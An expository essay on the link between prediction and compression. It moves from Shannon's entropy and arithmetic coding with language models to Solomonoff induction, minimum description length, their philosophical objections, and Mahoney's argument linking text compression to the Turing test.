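# Prediction as compression: from Shannon and Solomonoff to large language models

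## How does predicting a text compress it?

Lossless compression, which zip files use, stores data in fewer bits and lets a decoder recover the original exactly. Any program that predicts data can also be used to compress it, and the better its predictions, the smaller the file. The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on a related idea in the 1960s, and in 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia. Large language models have made this link more important. Their developers train them to predict the next piece of a text, and the models turned out to be able to write computer programs, translate, and work through mathematics problems.

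The tradition combines three distinct claims: that predicting data and compressing them are the same task, that the best compression of some data finds the regularities that produced them, and that compressing well takes intelligence. Only the equivalence of prediction and compression has been proved for every predictor, good or bad. Mathematicians have proved a version of the claim about regularities, but only for an ideal predictor that no computer can run. The claim about intelligence rests on argument and experiment.

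A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. A language model is a program, today nearly always a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Next-token training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next in its training text. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which uses a score for the model's own outputs or actions instead of given text. In-context learning is when a model adapts to a task from the text in its prompt, without changing its weights.

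### Why a probability is a length

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats communication as an engineering problem in which the receiver must identify which of a set of possible messages was sent, whatever the messages mean. Three binary digits, or bits, are enough to number eight equally likely messages, and M equally likely messages take log₂ M bits. Each has probability p = 1/M, so this length equals −log₂ p.

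When some messages are more likely than others, a good code uses fewer bits for the common ones. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code takes two bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 takes one bit for A, two for B and three for C or D, which averages 1.75 bits per letter. Each codeword is exactly −log₂ p bits long, where p is the probability of its letter. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends without separators.

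This length is the right one because only a limited number of codewords can be short. MacKay (2003), a textbook on information theory, compares this limit to a budget. Once A has the codeword 0, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. A codeword of length l uses up a share 2^−l of the possible strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, so shortening one codeword lengthens others. The average length is smallest when each message's share equals its probability p, which gives 2^−l = p, or l = −log₂ p.

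The average length under this best allocation is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the messages. It is the lowest average number of bits that any predictor or lossless compressor can reach on the source.

Suppose a source emits X nine times in ten and Y one time in ten, each letter independently of the others. Its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per letter. A run of 1,000 letters nearly always contains about 900 Xs and 100 Ys, and each such run has a probability of about 0.9^900 × 0.1^100, or 2^−469. There are therefore only about 2^469 such runs out of 2^1000 possible ones, so identifying one takes about 469 bits instead of 1,000. The other runs occur so rarely that giving them long codes adds little to the average length. Shannon proved that the same reasoning holds for sources in which each letter depends on the ones before it.

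All this assumes that whoever designs the code knows the probabilities. Someone who takes the lopsided source for a fair coin gives each letter 1/2, pays 1 bit per letter, and ends up with a file more than twice as long as it need be. Overconfidence also costs: a predictor that gives X a probability of 99% pays 0.68 bits on average, because each Y now costs 6.6. One that has the two letters the wrong way round pays 3 bits, three times what it would have cost to write the letters down uncompressed. If the true probabilities are p and the predictor gives q, the average cost is

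−Σ p log₂ q

which is the entropy plus a penalty for being wrong. Information theorists call the total the cross-entropy and the penalty the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is zero only when q equals p. The same holds for whole sequences, as a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), sets out: the expected code length is smallest when the predictor matches the process that generated the data, and it then equals the entropy of that process.

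### From letters to language models

The log loss of a single prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually occurred. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome given probability 1/2, 0.15 bits for one given 9/10, and about 10 bits for one given 1/1000. An outcome given probability zero has no code, so a predictor used for compression must give every possible outcome a nonzero probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding up the tokens' log losses gives −log₂ of the probability of the whole text, which is the length of its ideal code.

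Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, if they exist, so Shannon approximated them. With 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, each character takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. Using the real frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.11 bits in MacKay's table of English letters. Shannon then made samples by hand in which each letter depended on the one or two before it, and did the same with words. To get a letter that plausibly follows another, he opened a book at random, read until the first letter appeared, and wrote down the letter after it. Even text made from pairs of words contained stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". These were language models in the present sense of the term. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant when structure up to about eight letters back is taken into account, which implies about 2.4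 bits per character. In 1951 he followed this up with an experiment in which people guessed the next letter.

Today's models differ in how they calculate probabilities, but the quantity to minimize has stayed the same. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out that the training objective of current language models is exactly the expected code length, so these models are trained for maximum compression. Developers usually report the average per token rather than the total, and often use natural logarithms, which make each unit 1.44 bits. Neither choice changes which model scores best.

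Average loss per token can be misleading when comparing models that divide text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens will have fewer of them and a higher loss on each. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses the standard remedy of dividing the total log loss by the number of bytes in the raw text. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. A model that loses 3 bits per token, on tokens averaging four bytes, takes 0.75 bits per byte.

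### Arithmetic coding

The ideal length −log₂ p is often not a whole number, but real files consist of whole bits. A code with a separate codeword for each symbol, such as the widely used Huffman code, has to use a whole number of bits for each one. On the lopsided source above, it needs at least 1 bit per letter, because no codeword is shorter than that, so the whole saving is lost. Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, note that the waste can approach one bit per symbol and is worst when predictions are most confident, as a good predictor's often are.

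Shannon's solution, in principle, was to treat a long message as a single symbol, give each possible message a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and identify a message by a binary number in its stretch. But there are too many possible long messages to list. Arithmetic coding, which grew out of work by Peter Elias in the early 1960s and became practical in the 1970s, finds the right stretch without the list, using only the probabilities for the next token at each step.

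Suppose we want to compress the three-token text "the cat sat", and a language model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 at the start, "cat" 1/4 after "the", and "sat" 9/10 after "the cat". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary in a fixed order, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. If "the" comes first in that order, its slice runs from 0 to 0.5, and the encoder keeps only that slice.

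It then gets new probabilities from the model, given "the", and divides the remaining interval in the same way. If the tokens before "cat" in the order have a combined probability of 1/2, "cat" gets the third quarter of the interval, from 0.25 to 0.375. Finally, if "sat" comes last in the order, it gets the top nine-tenths of that interval.

| Token | Probability given | Remaining interval | Width | Bits settled so far |
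|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 | none |
| the | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 | 010 |
| sat | 9/10 | 0.2625 to 0.375 | 0.1125 | 010 |

The final width is the product of the three probabilities, 1/2 × 1/4 × 9/10 = 0.1125, and −log₂ 0.1125 is 3.15 bits. The encoder needs a binary fraction that identifies this interval. It can use 0.0101, because every binary fraction that begins with those digits lies between 0.3125 and 0.375, inside the interval. The file is 0101, which is four bits long. If the vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, fixed-length numbering would have taken 16 bits per token, or 48 bits in all.

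The last column of the table shows how the bits accumulate. Once the interval lies entirely in the lower half, the first digit must be 0, and the encoder can send it. "The" determines one digit and "cat" determines two more, matching their log losses in bits. "Sat" has a log loss of 0.15 bits and determines no digit by itself; the encoder needs a fourth digit only because the text ends there. In a longer text, the encoder would carry the narrowed interval forward, and a hundred more tokens as predictable as "sat" would add about 15 bits in total. A code that gave each token its own codeword would need at least 100 bits for them.

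To recover the text, the decoder reads 0101 as the number 0.3125. It runs the same model from the same blank start, lays out the same slices, and finds 0.3125 in the slice from 0 to 0.5, so the first token is "the". It gives "the" to the model, gets the same new probabilities as the encoder got, and finds the number in the slice for "cat". Repeating the step with "cat" gives "sat". The decoder only ever needs tokens it has already recovered. It also needs a signal to stop, because the same number would keep decoding to further tokens forever. Witten and colleagues use a special end symbol, which adds its own log loss like any other symbol. The interval soon gets too small for a computer's ordinary numbers, so practical versions output the settled digits and magnify what remains. The loss from limited precision is negligible.

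Arithmetic coding separates the model, which predicts the text, from the coder, which is a short, fixed program. Differences in compressed size therefore come from the model. Witten and colleagues encode a five-symbol message in about 14 bits using one table of letter frequencies, then calculate that a table fitted to that very message would reduce this to 9.6 bits. The second figure slightly overstates the savings, because the decoder would also need the fitted table. Sending a network with billions of weights would add far more data than sending a letter table, so whether language models are good compressors once their size is counted is a separate question from whether their predictions produce short codes.

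The encoder and decoder must also agree on the probabilities exactly. If the decoder's slice for some token begins even slightly further along, the number may fall in the neighbouring slice, and everything after it decodes incorrectly. This is a problem with large neural networks because rounding errors can depend on how the hardware groups its calculations, so the same model can return slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. SyFI's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a compressor that a University of Washington group built around a language model only after the company Thinking Machines had worked out how to make such models give repeatable results. Another tool, *ts_zip*, uses a small language model with 169 million weights. It compresses text into much smaller files than conventional programs do, but it needs a graphics processor to run at a reasonable speed, and one version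 may not open files made by another.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If it turns a text into a file of l bits, it uses a share 2^−l of the supply of codewords, the same share that a code based on probabilities would give a text with probability 2^−l. The compressor therefore implicitly assigns the text that probability, even if its designer never thought about probability. We can predict the next character by compressing the text so far, then compressing it again with each candidate added, and measuring how much the file grows. A candidate that adds no bits is twice as likely as one that adds one bit, and four times as likely as one that adds two.

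Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip, a standard compression program that replaces repeated strings with short references to their earlier occurrence. They gave it the first half of each row of pixels in a photograph and had it generate the second half, pixel by pixel. They did the same with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier. One reason is that gzip saves space on long repeats, and those savings don't show up when it is evaluated one byte at a time.

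Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, primed gzip's algorithm with Shakespeare and had it continue a character's name. Picking the best next byte failed because file sizes come in whole bytes, so most candidates tie, and one that adds a byte looks 256 times less likely than one that doesn't. Barry then had the program search over many spans of several characters and keep whichever compressed best. The output has speakers' names in capitals, line breaks in the right places and phrases such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel", but it makes no sense. Most of this weakness comes from gzip itself. We should expect a poor compressor to predict poorly, and gzip draws only on what it can copy from the previous 32 kilobytes.

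Whether a good compressor always makes a good predictor is a harder question. Compressed lengths give probabilities for whole texts, but the probability of a next token is a sum over every text that could follow it, which is far too many to add up. Comparing file sizes for just the text so far avoids this sum but can introduce an error at every step. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) illustrates this with a biased coin that comes up 0 with probability 0.6. File lengths in whole bits can express only ratios such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. The nearest to 60/40 is 67/33, which wastes about 0.014 bits per toss. This waste grows with the length of the text, reaching about 14 bits after a thousand tosses.

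In a paper published in October 2026, Mazor and colleagues settle when a better method exists. They consider efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some power of the text's length. Their result depends on the compressor being monotone, or order-preserving, which means that if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its compressed file also comes before the other's. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out its slices in order. They prove that from any efficient next-token predictor one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor whose average file length exceeds the predictor's average total log loss by at most 2 bits for the whole text, not per token. They also prove that from any efficient order-preserving compressor one can build an efficient next-token predictor whose average log loss is no greater than the compressor's average file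 length.

The first half of this is arithmetic coding. The second half turns a compressor into a predictor by feeding random bits to the decompressor and seeing what text comes out. A text with a compressed file of l bits appears whenever the random bits begin with that file, so its probability is at least 2^−l, which is what a predictor needs to match the compressor. To predict the next word, we first need the probability that the output begins with, say, "the cat". All texts that begin with "the cat" are next to one another in dictionary order, and because the compressor preserves order, the random strings that produce them also form a single block. Two binary searches, which repeatedly halve the range being searched, find the ends of the block, and its length gives the probability. Dividing the probability of "the cat sat" by that of "the cat" gives the probability that "sat" comes next.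 The whole output distribution is worked out once and used throughout, so errors do not accumulate from token to token.

Without order preservation, the strings for "the cat" may be scattered anywhere, so nothing guides the search. Mazor and colleagues show that this obstacle is real if one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly run backwards. Cryptographers can use such functions to build pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose the seed has n bits, the generator's output has 2n, and a text consists of the output followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator again. This code is optimal, since its length of n bits equals the entropy. An efficient predictor reading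 from left to right cannot distinguish the first 2n bits from coin tosses, so encoding them with its predictions takes close to 1 bit each. By the time it reaches the seed, the code is already about twice as long as the entropy. If the seed came first, an efficient predictor could compute everything after it, and the gap would disappear.

The condition is exact. If one-way functions do not exist, even in a weaker sense that requires them to be hard to reverse only at infinitely many input lengths, then every efficient compressor, whether or not it preserves order, yields an efficient predictor that is nearly as good. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, but no one has proved it, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP.

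With unlimited computing time, any compressor can be used as a predictor, because its file lengths assign a probability to every text and the next symbol's probability can be found by summing over continuations. When computing time is limited, this is still true of order-preserving compressors but, if cryptographers' unproved assumptions hold, not of all compressors. Mazor and colleagues suggest that this explains why predictors built from ordinary compressors have done so badly, but it can be only part of the explanation. Their counterexample is an artificial text with its key hidden at the end, and gzip does poorly on Shakespeare for simpler reasons. Language models depend on turning a predictor into a compressor, which requires no unproved assumption. Arithmetic coding can compress any text into a file at most 2 bits longer than the model's total log loss on that text.

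## Why should the shortest explanation predict best?

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, but it doesn't help in choosing the predictor. The shortest files come from using the probabilities of the process that generated the data, which are usually unknown. The sequence 0101010101, for example, could come from a repeating pattern or from chance. Solomonoff's answer was to use every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and to give more weight to those that take fewer bits to write down.

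### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. A million digits that repeat 01 have a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look random but come from a short calculation. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains all the tosses, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of n bits has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

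The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. A universal machine can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. Suppose a string has a 500-bit program on machine V, and an interpreter that lets machine U run V's programs takes 2,000 bits. The interpreter followed by the program makes a 2,500-bit program for U. The interpreter is the same for every string, so

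K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U(x) is the complexity of the string x on U, and c is the length of the interpreter. The same holds with the machines swapped and a different constant. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Over a gigabyte of text, 2,000 bits make no practical difference. Over a hundred symbols, they can outweigh anything in the data.

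No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that outputs a string, we would have to rule out every shorter program. But some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) gives the example of a loop that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, until the result is 4 or less. The loop had ended for every starting number up to more than sixty million, but no one then knew whether it always would. A compressor such as gzip therefore gives only an upper limit on a string's complexity.

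### A vote among all programs

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine output a given string. Imagine that the machine reads a tape of random bits, each of them 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of l bits appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^−l, so

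M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p. To avoid double counting, each program ends at the bit that completes x. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Mazor and colleagues' way of turning a compressor into a predictor works similarly, but with a single decompressor in place of the universal machine.

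Each program outputs one definite string, but the vote also includes hypotheses that only give probabilities. The source from the previous section emits X nine times in ten. One kind of program for its output consists of an arithmetic decoder set to those probabilities, followed by a compressed file. If the random tape begins with this decoder, the random bits after it serve as the file, and the decoder turns them into Xs and Ys in a ratio of about nine to one. All the programs that begin with this decoder therefore act together as a single hypothesis, "X with probability 0.9", with weight 2^−l, where l is the decoder's length.

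Solomonoff's predictor is thus a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of many hypotheses' predictions. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight of 2^−l. After each symbol, we multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that symbol, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. A hypothesis that gave the symbol zero probability has a weight of zero from then on. Prediction by this mixture is called Solomonoff induction, and Hutter later based AIXI, a theoretical model of an intelligent agent, on it.

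Most long programs have little effect on the prediction. For any string, one program lists the whole string and then adds a 0, and another of the same length lists it and adds a 1, so their effects cancel. Programs that can reproduce the data without listing them make the difference. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes, M(x) is always at least as large as the contribution of the shortest program, and this contribution often makes up much of the sum. The shortest explanation then predicts best in the sense that the continuation that gives the most compressible string gets most of the probability.

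The 1964 paper proved little of this. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the framework rigorous around 1970, and in 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that the predictions converge on the right ones. Some programs output part of a string and then run forever without adding to it, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them so that they add up to 1.

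### The cost of not knowing the source

Let w be the prior weight of some hypothesis μ in a mixture ξ. The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of these terms is w μ(x), so

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

total log loss of ξ ≤ total log loss of μ + log₂(1/w)

The mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than μ on any string, however long. The same kind of bound holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, whether or not any of them is true. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss is at most 20 bits more than that of the best one. Combined with arithmetic coding, the mixture gives an online code, in which the predictor learns while it encodes and the decoder repeats the learning, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the hypothesis.

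If μ is the true source, no other predictor has a lower expected loss, and not knowing μ at the start adds at most log₂(1/w) bits to the mixture's total loss, where w is the weight the mixture gives μ. In Solomonoff's mixture, the weight of a source is about 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The total excess loss is therefore at most about K bits.

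Solomonoff stated his theorem in terms of squared errors. If the predictor gives a symbol a probability of 0.7 and the true probability is 0.8, the squared error is 0.01. For strings of 0s and 1s, the squared error of a prediction is never more than 0.35 times its expected excess log loss in bits, so the bound on the total carries over:

expected total squared error ≤ ½ K ln 2 ≈ 0.35 K

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff explains why it matters that this total is finite. If the squared error at the nth symbol shrank only in proportion to 1/n, the total would grow without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds any number. The errors must therefore shrink faster than that in the long run. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the expected total is at most 347, so the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most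 about 35,000, however long the sequence is.

The bound holds on average over the sequences a source might produce, and it doesn't limit how late the errors can come. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff imagines asking the predictor questions about algebra until its errors are small, then switching to linguistics. The errors can become large again without violating the theorem, because a source that answers questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra.

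Data can overcome the initial preference for short hypotheses. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. One takes 10 bits to write down and treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. The other takes 30 bits and predicts that 0 and 1 will alternate forever. Their prior weights are 2^−10 and 2^−30, so the odds start at 2^20, or about a million, to 1 in favour of the coin. If the data do alternate, encoding each symbol takes 1 bit under the coin hypothesis and none under the alternation hypothesis, so the odds halve with each symbol and are even after 20.

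| Symbols seen | Odds, coin to alternation | Probability the mixture gives to the right next symbol | Mixture's total log loss so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.500 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.750 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 1 to 32 | 0.985 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.9995 | 20.0 |

The total loss levels off at 20 bits, which is log₂(1/w) for the alternation hypothesis when the two weights add up to 1. If the longer hypothesis saved only a tenth of a bit per symbol, it would need 200 symbols to offset those 20 bits.

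Now suppose that the symbols really are coin tosses. A hypothesis that lists the first 20 tosses and treats the rest as random needs at least 20 extra bits for the list. It saves 20 bits on those tosses and nothing afterwards, so it never makes the total shorter. More generally, the chance that a given hypothesis will, by luck, encode the data in at least s fewer bits than the true source is at most 2^−s. There are up to 2^l hypotheses of l bits, so the chance that any of them saves at least l + 10 bits this way is less than one in a thousand. A good fit from a short hypothesis is better evidence than the same fit from a long one, because fewer short hypotheses could have fitted by accident.

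### Two-part codes

A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then giving the data as encoded with that model. Its length is

length of the model + total log loss of the data under the model

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that makes this sum smallest. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a similar principle, minimum message length, in 1968. The sum is larger than it needs to be if the model is too simple, because the log loss stays high, or if the model is too elaborate, because the extra detail lengthens its description by more than it reduces the log loss.

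Take 1,000 letters from the source that emits X nine times in ten. A model that treats X and Y as equally likely takes almost no bits to describe, but encoding the data with it takes 1,000 bits. Including the frequency of X in the model reduces the data to about 469 bits. The frequency needs only about 6 bits, because 1,000 letters determine it only to within about 0.02, so the total is about 475 bits. A third model might use one frequency for letters that follow an X and another for letters that follow a Y. This adds about 4 bits to the model but saves less than 1 bit of data on average, because the letters are independent, so it is a worse choice under the principle. If each letter did depend on the one before, the savings would grow with the length of the text and soon exceed the 4 bits.

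Solomonoff takes an example with more structure from a doctoral thesis by A. Stolcke. The data are the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, and the models are grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings. One grammar lists the three strings, which takes 12 letters. Another has two rules: write ab, or write an a and a b with another string of the same kind between them. The right-hand sides of these rules take only five letters. The second grammar also allows longer strings, so it gives the three observed ones less probability overall and encodes them in 6 bits instead of 4.8, but its shorter rules save more than the extra 1.2 bits. It also predicts aaaabbbb, which was not in the data. A search that reduces the total length step by step gets from the first grammar to the second.

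Anyone applying the principle chooses a class of computable models in advance, which avoids the problem of programs that never stop. The principle can then find only patterns that some model in the class expresses. It also keeps only the best model, while Solomonoff's predictor averages over all its models. This makes little difference when one model gives a much shorter description than the rest, but when several are close, relying on one gives overconfident predictions. A mixture also compresses at least as well, since by the bound above its log loss is never greater than the length of the best two-part code with the same weights.

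Solomonoff saw minimum description length as derived from his own theory, but Rissanen saw a looser connection. Rissanen, quoted in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016), calls Kolmogorov complexity the main inspiration but says its role was "inspirational, only", because almost everything about it had to change to become practicable.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. A program that has output nothing new for a billion steps might still resume, so we can never be sure that we have found every program that contributes to M(x). Running more programs for longer improves our estimate of M(x), but we cannot find out how far it falls short. Predictions are even harder to estimate, because they are ratios of two such numbers. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that an estimate of a prediction can get worse with more computation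 before it settles.

Solomonoff replied that no computable predictor could give the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it and always outputs the symbol to which it gave the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, even though a program generates the whole sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a universal logic of induction. Solomonoff concluded that uncomputability is desirable, because only an uncomputable predictor can eventually find every computable pattern. He argued that approximations are enough in practice. Someone planning a route through many cities can measure each candidate and keep the shortest without knowing how far it is from the best possible route. Similarly, we can compare two models by the lengths of their two-part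 codes.

This works for comparing models, but it is weak advice on how to build a predictor. Researchers have approximated Solomonoff's predictor by limiting the programs' running time, and have trained neural networks to imitate it. But Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation if we choose the universal machine and the time limit to suit it. Every approximation also loses the guarantee of finding all computable patterns, and the theory doesn't rank approximations by how well they will predict in the near future.

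The choice of machine raises a separate problem. For any string, however irregular, someone could design a universal machine that outputs it after reading a single bit, making the string about as simple as a string can be on that machine. The difference in complexity per symbol between any two fixed machines approaches zero as the string gets longer, but we can make the difference for a given string as large as we like by choosing the machines to suit it.

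Solomonoff long considered this a serious flaw and looked for an objectively best machine. When he thought he had found one, he realized that he didn't want to use it, because it would leave no way to include what people know before they see the data. He compared two doctors, one who goes strictly by the book and one who also draws on experience with patients, and said that as a patient he would prefer the second. He also gave the example of someone who has crossed a street twice without being hit by a car. That record alone suggests no risk, while a mixture that gives equal weight to every possible accident rate puts the risk at one in four. Both estimates are absurd. Two crossings are too few to correct a bad prior, so a better estimate has to come from what people already know about streets.

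Anyone who gives that reply gives up the claim to objectivity. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published a proof in 2013 that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the prior weights of a Bayesian mixture. Defenders can still answer that, given enough data, predictors based on different machines come to agree. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this conflicts with their earlier answer about approximations. The full predictors converge on the same probabilities for any computable source, but their computable approximations, which are the only versions anyone can use, do not always converge.

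The convergence theorem also assumes that the source is computable. The source can still be random, since only its probabilities have to be computable, not the outcomes. But we have no guarantee that nature is computable even in this sense. The best reply is the mixture bound. Whatever the source, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any given computable predictor. In 2016 Sterkenburg considered this the more promising way to read the theory, since it seems natural to say that all the prediction methods people can design are computable, even if the world isn't. Ten years later he stressed that, by the same reasoning, people can't use Solomonoff's predictor, because it isn't computable. A finite mixture can avoid this problem. A mixture of a million computable predictors is itself computable if its weights are, and with equal weights it loses at most 20 bits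 more than the best of them on any data.

Sterkenburg argues that the theory doesn't prove Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Much of the theory's appeal comes from seeming to do so, because the predictor favours short descriptions and its predictions provably converge on the true probabilities. But the mixture bound holds for any prior weights, provided that the true source has a weight above zero. The predictions would still converge if we gave some very complicated hypotheses the largest weights. The predictor is reliable because it includes every computable source and the proof assumes that the true source is one of these.

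*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) is among the works that defend the approach on philosophical grounds. One such defence derives the preference for short programs from a principle of indifference. If each bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, programs of equal length get equal weight, and each extra bit halves it. Sterkenburg replies that equal probabilities are not essential, because a tape of biased bits would produce exactly the same class of predictors, though paired with different machines.

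Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, however. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can add up to at most 1, and there are 2^l strings of l bits, so the average weight of a hypothesis of length l can't exceed 2^−l. The argument about lucky fits works for any code that someone fixes before seeing the data. Neither argument determines which hypotheses should get the short codes. With a poor choice, the predictor may need so much data to recover that the guarantee is useless in practice. Any predictor that people can run favours some patterns over others, and Sterkenburg concludes that the useful questions are which patterns a method favours and what kinds of data those patterns suit.

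## Why would good compression require intelligence?

In human writing, many patterns depend on what the text is about. Hutter's example in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* is a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two document formats, with twelve words missing. A reader who knows no English can fill a few gaps by copying words from similar places nearby. Filling in "represented" takes grammar, "two" takes counting the items in a list, and "SGML", the name of a related format, takes knowledge of the subject. Raising the probability of a missing word from 1/1000 to 1/2 saves about 9 bits, so each of these abilities makes the file smaller.

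The example shows that knowledge helps with compression, but a program might also produce small files in some less intelligent way. To rule this out, we need a definition of intelligence and an argument that good compression leads to it. Matt Mahoney, Hutter and Ilya Sutskever have given such arguments, each with a different idea of intelligence.

### Mahoney: a perfect model of dialogue

Mahoney, who runs a benchmark for text compression, uses Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that an ideal text compressor could pass this test. Let P(s) be the probability that people would produce the string s, which may be a whole conversation. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then

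P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. A machine that knows P can draw its answers at random with these probabilities. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's, and no judge can do better than chance.

Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant have the same P, and that the judge notices any departure from it. Dropping either assumption makes the game easier for the machine. If people differ, the judge has to accept some variation, and a judge who misses odd answers can't count them against the machine. The argument works only if P covers conversations, so an exact model of encyclopedia articles would not be enough.

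An earlier version, by Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), compares cross-entropies. Let L(x), M(x) and J(x) be the probabilities that the human, the machine and the judge give to a response x. The judge takes the contestant whose responses are less surprising to be the human, so the machine wins if

−Σ M(x) log₂ J(x) < −Σ L(x) log₂ J(x)

The machine can win even against a judge who knows exactly how people answer (J = L). Suppose people answer "What are roses?" with "flowers" 60% of the time, "plants" 30% and "shrubs" 10%. This judge needs 1.30 bits on average to encode a person's answer. A machine that always answers "flowers" wins because its answer takes only 0.74 bits.

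The same machine would be a poor compressor. If it gives "flowers" a probability of 99% and splits the rest evenly, encoding people's actual answers takes 3.07 bits on average, compared with 1.30 using the true probabilities. To compress optimally, the machine's probabilities, M, have to equal people's, L. Mahoney concludes that optimal text compression is a harder problem than the imitation game. A judge who asked more than one question could catch this machine by noticing that it never gives an unusual answer, but Mahoney's judge doesn't look for that.

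Mahoney's argument therefore shows that ideal compression would be enough to pass the test. It doesn't show that passing requires ideal compression, or that a compressor halfway to the ideal is halfway to passing. We can estimate how close a model would have to be. Suppose its log loss over a whole conversation exceeds that of the true probabilities by D bits on average. A judge reads one transcript, which is equally likely to come from the person or the machine. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the judge is right with a probability of at most

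½ + ½ √(½ D ln 2)

For D = 0.1, the bound is 59%. But if a conversation has 5,000 characters and the model uses an extra 0.01 bits on each, D is 50 and the bound is above 100%, and therefore uninformative.

A model with an excess that small can still have a serious weakness. Suppose a question that takes reasoning comes up once in 1,000 characters, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/16 where a person would be certain. The model then needs 4 more bits to encode the answer, which adds 0.004 bits per character in a language whose entropy is roughly 1 bit per character. Slightly misjudging where people put commas could add as much.

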